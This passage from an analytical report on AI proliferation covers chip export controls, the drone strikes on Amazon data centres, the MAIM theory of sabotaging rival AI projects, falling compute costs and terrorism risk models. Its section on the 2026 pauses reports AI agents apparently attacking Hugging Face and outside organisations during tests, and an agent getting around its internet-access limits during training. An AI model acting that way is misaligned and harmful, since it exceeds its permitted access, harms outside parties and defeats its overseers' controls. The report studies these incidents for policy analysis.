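Advanced AI chips are another point of control because so few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses to print circuits. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict sales of the best AI chips to China by requiring exporters to get a licence. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

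Such controls depend on politics as much as on technology. The United Arab Emirates spent years persuading American officials to sell it the best chips and eventually got the same access as European countries, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A customer in a restricted country can also try to rent chips abroad.

Others smuggle AI chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden. If all the chips were H100s in one place, 140,000 of them could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 140 days. In practice they would be scattered among many buyers, so the controls probably still made such a run much harder.

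A smaller project would need to smuggle relatively few chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. At $45,000 each, that is about 3,600 chips. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs a third as many to finish in 100 days. Export controls can therefore slow a government that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are unlikely to stop a well-funded group that wants a thousand.

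In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to know where every high-end chip is. They suggest tracking shipments and inventories, having countries report suspicious orders to their allies, and updating the chips' built-in software so that each one reveals its location. This would help most with chips that haven't been sold yet, because it would be hard to add a tracker to the millions already in use, especially those whose owners don't want one.

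### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

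Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company lost services. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the Abu Dhabi and Bahrain sites were still mostly offline more than six months after the strikes. Some customers' data was permanently lost, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). In July, Iran claimed that it had also destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), but the Journal's report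 described Amazon as still repairing its Bahrain site.

These were ordinary cloud facilities. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military, and there is no sign that they meant to stop anyone from training an AI model. But AI data centres are usually much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and The Wall Street Journal puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. Their guards and fences cannot stop a long-range drone, which costs about $35,000.

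The strikes have affected where companies build. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it hadn't signed a lease. Officials there have considered putting data centres underground or surrounding them with anti-drone defences. So an attacker can drive AI projects out of its region, but companies can build the same data centres in a safer country.

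### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states will eventually attack one another's AI projects. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

Their reasoning starts with a state racing to build an AI system far better than anyone else's. The state could dominate its rivals if it succeeds, or endanger everyone if it loses control of the system. Rivals lose either way, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait. A state that expects this has little reason to start the race. The three authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation, even without a treaty.

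They set out a ladder of increasingly severe attacks.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Hidden sabotage | Corrupting training data or model weights, making GPUs fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or the power plant that serves it |
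| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Burying the data centre wouldn't solve the developer's problem, in their view. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding chips later would be harder still. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during the years of construction.

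The history of nuclear programmes supports the claim that states attack when they feel threatened. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states that felt sufficiently threatened.

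It is much weaker evidence that such attacks are reliable. Most of the 16 attacks that Kreps and Fuhrmann examined caused little or no delay. A developer that loses a few months may still win the race, and may respond to the attack by working faster and more secretly, as Saddam tried to do.

MAIM also lacks a clear trigger. An AI project becomes a bid for dominance only gradually, which makes the change harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, and commercial developers routinely train a stronger model every few months. Under MAIM, a project is at risk as soon as any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable danger. The developer can't know beforehand what rivals will consider unacceptable, and two rivals may disagree.

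Hidden sabotage makes the confusion worse because training runs often go wrong by themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts this as an advantage, since it helps saboteurs avoid detection. But a developer that thinks the sabotage was a bug won't be deterred by it. Developers may also blame an ordinary bug on sabotage and strike back at a country that did nothing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals reduce these dangers by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting each other inspect them. An AI inspector might one day report whether a facility was obeying the rules without revealing its secrets. These measures are sensible, but they require much of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

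Another difficulty for an attacker is that the developer may move its work to a new site if one is destroyed, as Amazon's customers did in March. The five largest developers together use less than half of the world's AI chips, so there is a lot of capacity to move to. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so spreading them out would slow the developer and make training less efficient. But the attacker would then face something more like Iran's many sites than the single target at Osirak.

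An attack on the data centre achieves even less once training is over. The permanent losses at Amazon show that a strike can wipe out data when the only copies are on site, but a developer that feared a strike would keep copies of the weights in several places. A rival could be sure of stopping a model from spreading only by acting before anyone finished training it.

The greatest objection is the risk of war. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been possible, perhaps likely, if India's prime minister had gone ahead with a strike on Pakistan's main enrichment plant in the 1980s. American officials decided against bombing nuclear sites in China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of what might follow. States have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals several times, but the only attempt Fuhrmann describes is Iraq's in 1991, when it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and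 missed. The rivals that matter most for MAIM, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would restrain only states with something to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this and proposes controls over chips, weights and access to keep dangerous models from terrorists. A standoff between superpowers might delay the next generation of AI, but it would not stop anyone else from using the older models they can already run.

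### The pauses of 2026

Some programmes stop because the people in charge decide to stop them. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work, though neither abandoned any of it permanently.

OpenAI's pause followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

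Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. This time it paused training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models, with some exceptions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on simulated networks, so at least some work with OpenAI's strongest models had restarted.

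The pauses show that a company can stop a very expensive programme within days, with no foreign threat and no law requiring it. But such stops tend to be limited. Both companies paused particular kinds of work in response to their own accidents and kept their existing models. Both also had competitors. If the best open-weight models are four months behind, a two-week pause loses about an eighth of that lead, and a pause of several months could lose all of it.

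### Why cheaper programmes are harder to stop

Export controls, satellite surveillance and sabotage all work best against large, expensive programmes. One mid-range estimate is that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a project to develop that capability would become much smaller within three years.

| Project | H100 chips | Power | Price of the chips |
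|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 195,000 | 270 MW | Almost $9 billion |
| The same capability a year later | 32,500 | 45 MW | $1.5 billion |
| Two years later | 5,400 | 7.5 MW | $240 million |
| Three years later | 900 | 1.3 MW | $41 million |
| Running a finished open-weight model | 16 | 0.02 MW | $0.7 million |

The table assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate and that chips don't change, and it leaves out staff and experiments. Even so, the amount of hardware needed clearly falls over time. The first project would be visible from space and need a large share of a manufacturer's chip production. The project three years later would fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre, and the smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up handled enough chips for about four projects of that size. The equipment in the last row draws about as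 much power as three home electric car chargers.

The cost barrier and outside control therefore weaken together. While a capability costs billions, few can afford it and outsiders have a good chance of finding those who try. By the time a criminal gang can afford it, the signs that would have exposed the gang have also disappeared. Nuclear programmes, which still need a plant, have never shrunk this far.

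A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading has to act in the first year or two, much as the most effective strikes on nuclear programmes came early. At that stage it may not know the capability is dangerous. Later it would have to monitor thousands of small data centres, or rely on their operators to ask what their customers are doing.

A small hidden project can still fail because of internal problems, as Aum Shinrikyo's did, but this is less likely if the group starts with a finished model built by someone else.

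### AI and hidden nuclear programmes

AI may also change how well governments can find nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state hide a bomb programme and those that help others detect it. They express the balance as:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index, P is the ability to evade detection at time t, and D is the ability to detect. A positive RAI means that a secret programme is more likely than not to stay secret. Allison and Herzog start with P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30, because most specialists think that detectors are well ahead today. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure either ability on such a scale.

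New technology could make nuclear weapons programmes easier to hide. A language model could help less experienced engineers design centrifuges or reactors, and 3D printing could make parts that a state would otherwise have to import under the scrutiny of export officials. Software can also help detect these programmes by searching satellite images for unusual heat, or shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. The IAEA already uses AI to improve remote monitoring.

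Allison and Herzog expect general AI models and the detection of secret nuclear programmes to develop at different speeds. Companies improve the models continuously because customers pay for them, whereas governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers only after the world learned in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden. Between bursts, a state that wanted a bomb might have a few years in which it was unusually easy to hide its programme.

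How easily inspectors can detect a nuclear programme that uses AI depends on whether AI reduces the size of the enrichment plant or only the number of designers. Enrichment still requires machinery, electricity and uranium, which all leave traces. Final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, so inspectors have always concentrated on the material. They can keep looking in the same places if AI only improves the design work, but they will need to look for other signs if it also makes enrichment possible in a much smaller building.

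## Does a larger number of holders make use more likely?

More holders make use more likely if the new holders are as willing to attack as the existing ones, but a few reckless holders can be more dangerous than hundreds of cautious ones. A high price therefore helps most if it keeps out the people most likely to use the weapon. So far, few groups have tried to kill thousands of people, and most terrorists choose simple, reliable weapons. AI could change this by enabling more people to do great harm, even if no one's intentions change.

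### The simplest model

A holder here means anyone who has the weapon and could use it. Suppose there are n holders, and each has the same probability p of using the weapon in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one holder refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one use in a year is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Holders | Each holder's chance of using the weapon in a year | Chance of at least one use in a year |
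|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 9 | 5% | 37% |

These probabilities are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. In this example, use is about twice as likely with nine holders at 5% each as with 200 at 0.1% each, so the risk depends on who the holders are as well as how many there are.

As long as the overall chance of an attack is small, it is roughly n × p, the number of holders times each holder's chance of attacking. Halving the number of holders therefore doesn't reduce the risk if those who remain are twice as likely to attack. Holders can also differ in how likely they are to attack. If one group with a 5% yearly chance joined nine states with a 0.1% chance each, the yearly risk would rise from 0.9% to 5.9%. Adding about 50 states with a 0.1% chance each would raise the risk by the same amount.

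The risk also builds up over time. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of using its weapons each year, the chance of at least one use in ten years is 9% with nine holders, and use is almost certain with 1,000.

### When holders affect one another

The formula treats each holder's decision as independent, but armed groups copy one another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, refined suicide bombing, and how groups elsewhere then adopted similar tactics. Imitation can make the second and third uses of a weapon much more likely, though not the first.

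Many holders may also react to the same event, such as a war. Suppose that 1,000 holders would never use a weapon in 99 years out of 100, but that each has a 10% chance of using it in the hundredth. Each holder's average chance is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one use in a given year is about 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if they acted independently. In the hundredth year, though, about 100 of them would attack. Terrorism does cluster in wars. Recent editions of the Global Terrorism Index, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, found that about nine in ten attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism happened in countries in conflict.

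Deterrence can make use less likely as the number of holders grows. If a lone holder has a 5% chance of using a weapon, and the chance drops to 1% for each side once a rival has one too, the total risk falls from 5% to about 2%. But deterrence requires each side to be able to tell who attacked it and have a target to strike back at, which may be possible between two governments but isn't against a hidden cell.

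All the holders also face the same defences. When a software company fixes a flaw, every attack that relied on it fails against anyone who has installed the fix. If better defences cut the success rate from 50% to 5%, 1,000 attackers can do only as much damage as 100 could before. A new way around the defences raises the success rate, and it can spread as fast as a fix.

### From intent to harm

To use a weapon, a holder has to want to, try to and succeed, so p is a product of three probabilities:

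p = intent × attempt × success

Intent is the chance that a holder wants to use the weapon. Attempt is the chance that a holder who wants to use it will try in a given year, and success is the chance that the attempt works. The expected harm from each holder is p times the scale of a successful attack.

Suppose 10,000 groups and individuals could get a weapon, 1% of them want to use it, a tenth of those try each year, and 5% of attempts succeed. That makes ten attempts a year and one success every two years. A higher price that excluded half of the 10,000 would halve the number of successes only if it excluded half of the 100 who want to use the weapon, and would not change the number if it excluded none of them.

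Counting attacks can also mislead, because they differ so much in scale. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier estimates that a chemical or biological terrorist attack killing ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Attacks with more than 1,000 casualties would then be about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person. If that pattern held, the rare large attacks would cause most of the deaths, so a barrier that stopped only small attacks would save few lives. There have been too few large attacks to be confident that the pattern holds.

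### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Someone planning a biological attack has to complete a series of steps, and failure at any of them ends the plan. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model this "risk chain" to compare people with few resources to those with a lot of power. They assume that there are a great many weak actors and a few extremely strong ones, that the steps are independent, and that an actor's chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is low for weak actors and levels off near certainty for strong ones.

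In the model, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But according to *Who Should We Fear More*, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source when an attack takes fewer steps.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 50% chance of succeeding at every step, five strong actors each have a 95% chance, and all of them try.

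| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes by 5 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 3.9 |

If an attack takes 15 steps, a successful attacker is about 76 times more likely to be strong than weak, but if it takes five, the attacker is eight times more likely to be weak. AI can reduce the number of steps an attacker has to complete. AISI's simulated takeover of a company's network had 32 steps, but someone using a model that can do all of them has only a few left to do themselves.

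The steps may also differ in difficulty, and the hardest one limits the overall chance of success. If a small group has a one-in-1,000 chance of completing that step, its overall chance can't be higher, however much AI helps with the others.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that anyone who wanted a new organism to cause a global catastrophe would need to know how it would spread in the real world. Its spread depends mostly on its surroundings, so nobody can work it out from the organism's genes. He thinks this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and that even a superintelligent AI couldn't solve it because it would lack the data. He concludes that only well-resourced actors could succeed, and that intelligence agencies should look for large programmes instead of restricting thousands of small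 laboratories.

Montague's figures come from reasoning rather than measurement. His argument covers only new organisms that spread by themselves, so it applies little to a group that would be satisfied with killing hundreds of people with a known poison. He also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors make up most of the danger, but their abstract gives that result only for short chains. If he is right that one step is vastly harder than the rest, their model supports his conclusion.

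### What could raise the risk of terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues use a similar formula for catastrophic terrorism, in which expected harm is the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity. Their attempt rate includes intent. They consider how wars that aren't between great powers could increase each of these three factors as AI improves.

| Route | More attempts | More successes | More severe attacks | Confidence |
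|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups learn skills or get weapons in war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

These ratings are for the likelihood of an increase, not its size, so a "highly likely" increase could be tiny. They also apply only if armed groups get hold of capable AI systems, and they describe the future. For the near term, Kempkey and colleagues think it only a realistic possibility that AI planning help will lead to more attempts or more successes, and unlikely that it will make attacks more severe.

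They think war zones are the most likely route to more successful attacks, because fighters there learn things that nobody can download, such as how to keep a weapon working while an enemy tries to stop it. So far, human skill has spread this way rather than AI. Even the spread of skill is hard to trace, as drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before the reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine for training.

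### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The chain of events leading to use would be shortest for a weapon that anyone could make at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a weapon. He starts from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery instead of fissile material.

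In Bostrom's scenario, the government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed researchers would work out why. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. Society survives in his optimistic version through constant surveillance and summary executions for possessing banned materials, and breaks down entirely in his pessimistic one.

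Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. If one person in ten million were like this, there would be about 800 of them. If each had a 1% chance a year of building and using a civilisation-destroying weapon, at least one use a year would be almost certain, even if nobody else ever used one.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to use and still let this group devastate civilisation. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He thinks nobody should confidently rule out a technology this dangerous, though he doesn't claim that one exists. If one appeared, better policing, stronger international cooperation or an affordable defence might prevent the disaster.

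The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is heading towards easy mass destruction and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on strong government. Today's AI weapons support his doubts. A swarm of a million drones would cost about $440 million, and a biological weapon still takes skilled laboratory work. Cyberattacks are cheap, but few kill anyone.

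Bostrom's thought experiment is not evidence of how likely such a weapon is, because he assumes that it is easy to make. But it does show why a cost barrier matters for a weapon with no good defence. Governments can negotiate with nine nuclear powers, but if people could make the weapon from common items such as batteries, governments would have to monitor everyone who owned them.

### When well-meaning people act alone

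In Bostrom's story, someone who opposes the ban might publish the secret, believing that this will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine cases like this in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people could each take the same step, all want what is best for everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Only one of them has to act, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits.

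The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is now the chance that any one of them wrongly thinks a harmful step is worthwhile:

p = 1 − F(−V)

V is the true value of the step, which is negative if it does harm, and F(x) is the chance that a person's error is below x. Suppose V is −1, and people's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the step is worthwhile. The chance that at least one person takes it is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

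One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. Another is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, it seems only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of an American magazine worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

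Companies deciding whether to release open-weight models are in a similar position. If ten of them have models with the same dangerous capability and nine hold back, the tenth can still make it available to everyone. At the error rate in the example, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten well-meaning companies would release a harmful model.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position lift the curse by sharing what they know, voting or following existing laws. If they can't communicate, each should demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule is for each person to act only if their own estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

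An obvious objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of the officials who could have leaked them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from some excess of independent action.

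Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that the people in the simplest model ignore what others do. Someone who knows that nineteen others could have acted and sees that none has should doubt their own judgment. That would weaken the curse, but only if the person knows how many others had the chance.

The historical objection applies much less to weapons. Ellsberg gave the public information, and it is hard to think of a similar benefit from one group's decision to attack a city. Still, because of the unilateralist's curse, limiting a weapon to well-intentioned holders doesn't make it safe if each can use it alone. A government that sincerely believes an attack would prevent a worse war could be the one that has made the largest mistake.

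Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who think something is a bad idea may never acquire the ability to do it, so the owners of a purpose-built weapon may be more willing to use it than most people would be. This doesn't apply to a general AI model, because most of its users got it for ordinary work. Counting everyone who has downloaded a model would greatly exaggerate the number of likely attackers.

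### Those who can and those who want to

Few people have both wanted to cause mass deaths and been able to. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to and had the money, but its biological weapons failed. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports group discussions in which Swiss life scientists said that many of the tools had existed for years, but that they knew of only one large-scale misuse of research, the 2001 anthrax letters.

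One reason may be that most people able to do great harm have no wish to. Becoming an expert takes years, and experts usually have a career to lose and colleagues who would notice strange behaviour. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument in a January 2026 essay, and warned that AI could give people who want to do great harm the ability they have lacked.

Suppose one person in a million would like to kill thousands of people, and one in 10,000 has the ability. If the wish and the ability were unrelated, about one person in the world would have both. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in 100, that number would rise to about 80, even if nobody became more violent. The increase would be larger still if today's experts are less likely than other people to want to kill on that scale, because the newcomers would not have gone through the training that filters out people who do.

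How far this will happen depends on what people need in order to make such weapons. The bioengineer Drew Endy, interviewed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, names three obstacles to biological weapons: an inherited taboo, the difficulty beginners face and the lack of tacit knowledge. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but in the 2025 trial beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the main laboratory tasks than those without it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a similar warning from a 2008 article, that almost anybody might be able to create new organisms in a garage, and treats the supposed threat from amateur biologists as a myth.

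Groups also have practical reasons for restraint. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and could lose its support by killing indiscriminately. This constrains a lone attacker or a doomsday cult less. AI may help these people most, since they have the fewest colleagues to ask for advice.

### Why most terrorists use simple weapons

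Even people who want to kill many others usually choose weapons they know will work. Kempkey and colleagues cite Europol figures for the European Union in 2024 that include 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings. Extremists used generative AI mainly for propaganda and hate speech. Simple methods can also kill many people. On 11 September 2001, 19 men with knives and box cutters hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people.

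An untested weapon may fail, and testing it may attract the police. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, probably because the reader still has to get the materials, build the device and plant it unnoticed. In 2025 several attackers in the United States used AI tools in their planning, including those behind the New Orleans truck attack and the bombing of a Palm Springs clinic. Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that the tools made the attacks more effective than they would have been with ordinary methods.

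AI has an advantage over manuals, which can't answer questions, and over human advisers, who may talk to the police, but it can't supply explosives. In 2015 a French extremist, Grégoire Moutaux, offered a Ukrainian soldier €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers and 125 kilograms of TNT. The soldier told the security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested Moutaux at the border the following year. Better advice on planning his 15 intended attacks wouldn't have prevented his arrest.

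Experts differ on how much new technology will change terrorism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) predicts that AI won't transform terrorism overnight but will make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. Analysts cited in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) think that the jihadi movement is too fractured to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the 2001 attacks, but that new technology poses equally dangerous threats.

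The preference for simple weapons protects against the use of AI weapons only while they are harder to use than guns and explosives. Once drones became cheap and easy to fly, hundreds of armed groups adopted them, and the same could happen with other AI weapons. It will probably happen sooner with cyberattacks, which a model can mostly carry out by itself, than with biological weapons.

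## Are states less likely than others to use these weapons?

States attack one another with drones every day, though none has attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon since 1945. They tend to hold back when a weapon is extremely destructive and the victim can retaliate, but most AI weapons so far don't meet both conditions. Keeping AI weapons away from armed groups would prevent some attacks, but the governments that already use these weapons most would still have them.

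### What states have to lose

A government has cities, armed forces and an economy that an enemy can destroy, and its leaders usually want to stay in power. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, by contrast, was trying to bring about the apocalypse he had predicted.

Victims can usually tell which state to retaliate against, because radar and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site.

States can also make agreements and impose them on their own citizens. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Agreements work less well when nobody can check them. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

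How likely a holder is to use these weapons depends on how much it has to lose and whether others can reach it. Some armed groups resemble states in both respects, and the Houthis are closer to a government than to a doomsday cult. They govern much of Yemen's population, so the United States had ports and airfields to bomb, and in May 2025 they agreed to stop attacking American ships in return for an end to the bombing. A hidden cell has no ports to bomb and may have nobody who can negotiate for it.

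### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Deterrence, in the form of mutual assured destruction, is the usual explanation for why the superpowers didn't use nuclear weapons against each other in the Cold War, but it doesn't explain why they also spared enemies that had none. The United States didn't use them in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan, although both wars ended in failure.

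The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable, whatever their military value. The public may feel less strongly. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers in a hypothetical war. Leaders may also have avoided using nuclear weapons for practical reasons, such as a lack of suitable targets or fear of setting a precedent.

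Luck played some part as well. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. Kempkey and colleagues describe the superpowers' handling of Cold War crises as successful but "sometimes barely successful". That success relied on direct communication, hours to decide, and a shared understanding of what might start a nuclear war.

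Eighty-one years without nuclear use is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of use had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had a 92% chance of getting through those years without an attack. At 1% a year, that chance would have been 44%, and at 3%, about 8%. The record therefore makes a yearly risk well above 3% unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was closer to 0.1% or 1%.

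Both deterrence and the taboo are easier to maintain when everyone can see that someone has crossed a line. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that "none" is an easier limit to agree on than "only a little", and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Drones have no such line. One pilot steers the drone all the way to the target, another marks the target and lets the software finish the attack, and a third sends the drone to an area and lets the software select a target. From the ground, all three attacks may look the same.

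### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether war would be less likely if more states had nuclear weapons.

Waltz thought that more nuclear states might be better. He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win with acceptable losses, and they often misjudge those losses. Nuclear weapons leave little room for this mistake, since even a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities. A poor state therefore needs only a small arsenal to be safe, and even a brutal ruler will be careful around a state that has one. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly so that each new owner and its neighbours had time to adjust.

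Sagan replied that large organisations, not leaders, look after nuclear weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. They may fail to protect their own arsenal unless civilians insist, and they have reasons to hide mistakes. Accidents also happen in ways nobody anticipated. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm then rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons.

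In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil and started a war that killed roughly 1,000 soldiers. Sagan thought nuclear weapons had made Pakistan's army bolder, while Waltz pointed out that the war stayed small.

Neither view gives much support to the idea that AI weapons are safe if only states have them. Waltz argues that states are careful because nuclear retaliation would be catastrophic, but a $440 drone doesn't threaten anything comparable. If Sagan is right, a weapon that only governments have can still go off by accident or end up under a reckless general's control.

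### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry says that Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry is also the source of most of the other detail in The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian losses that Ukraine claimed, or about 70%. A Latvian intelligence agency put drones' share of all deaths and injuries at 70–80%, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026).

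The totals may be too high. The Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?* (2026) cites an independent estimate of nearly 1.2 million Russian casualties between February 2022 and December 2025, or about 26,000 a month. Ukraine's figure for September is almost 80% higher, even though it leaves out the lightly wounded. The war has probably become deadlier, but Ukrainian units also have a reason to overcount because they earn points for confirmed hits, though they must submit video of each one. Russia publishes no casualty figures for comparison.

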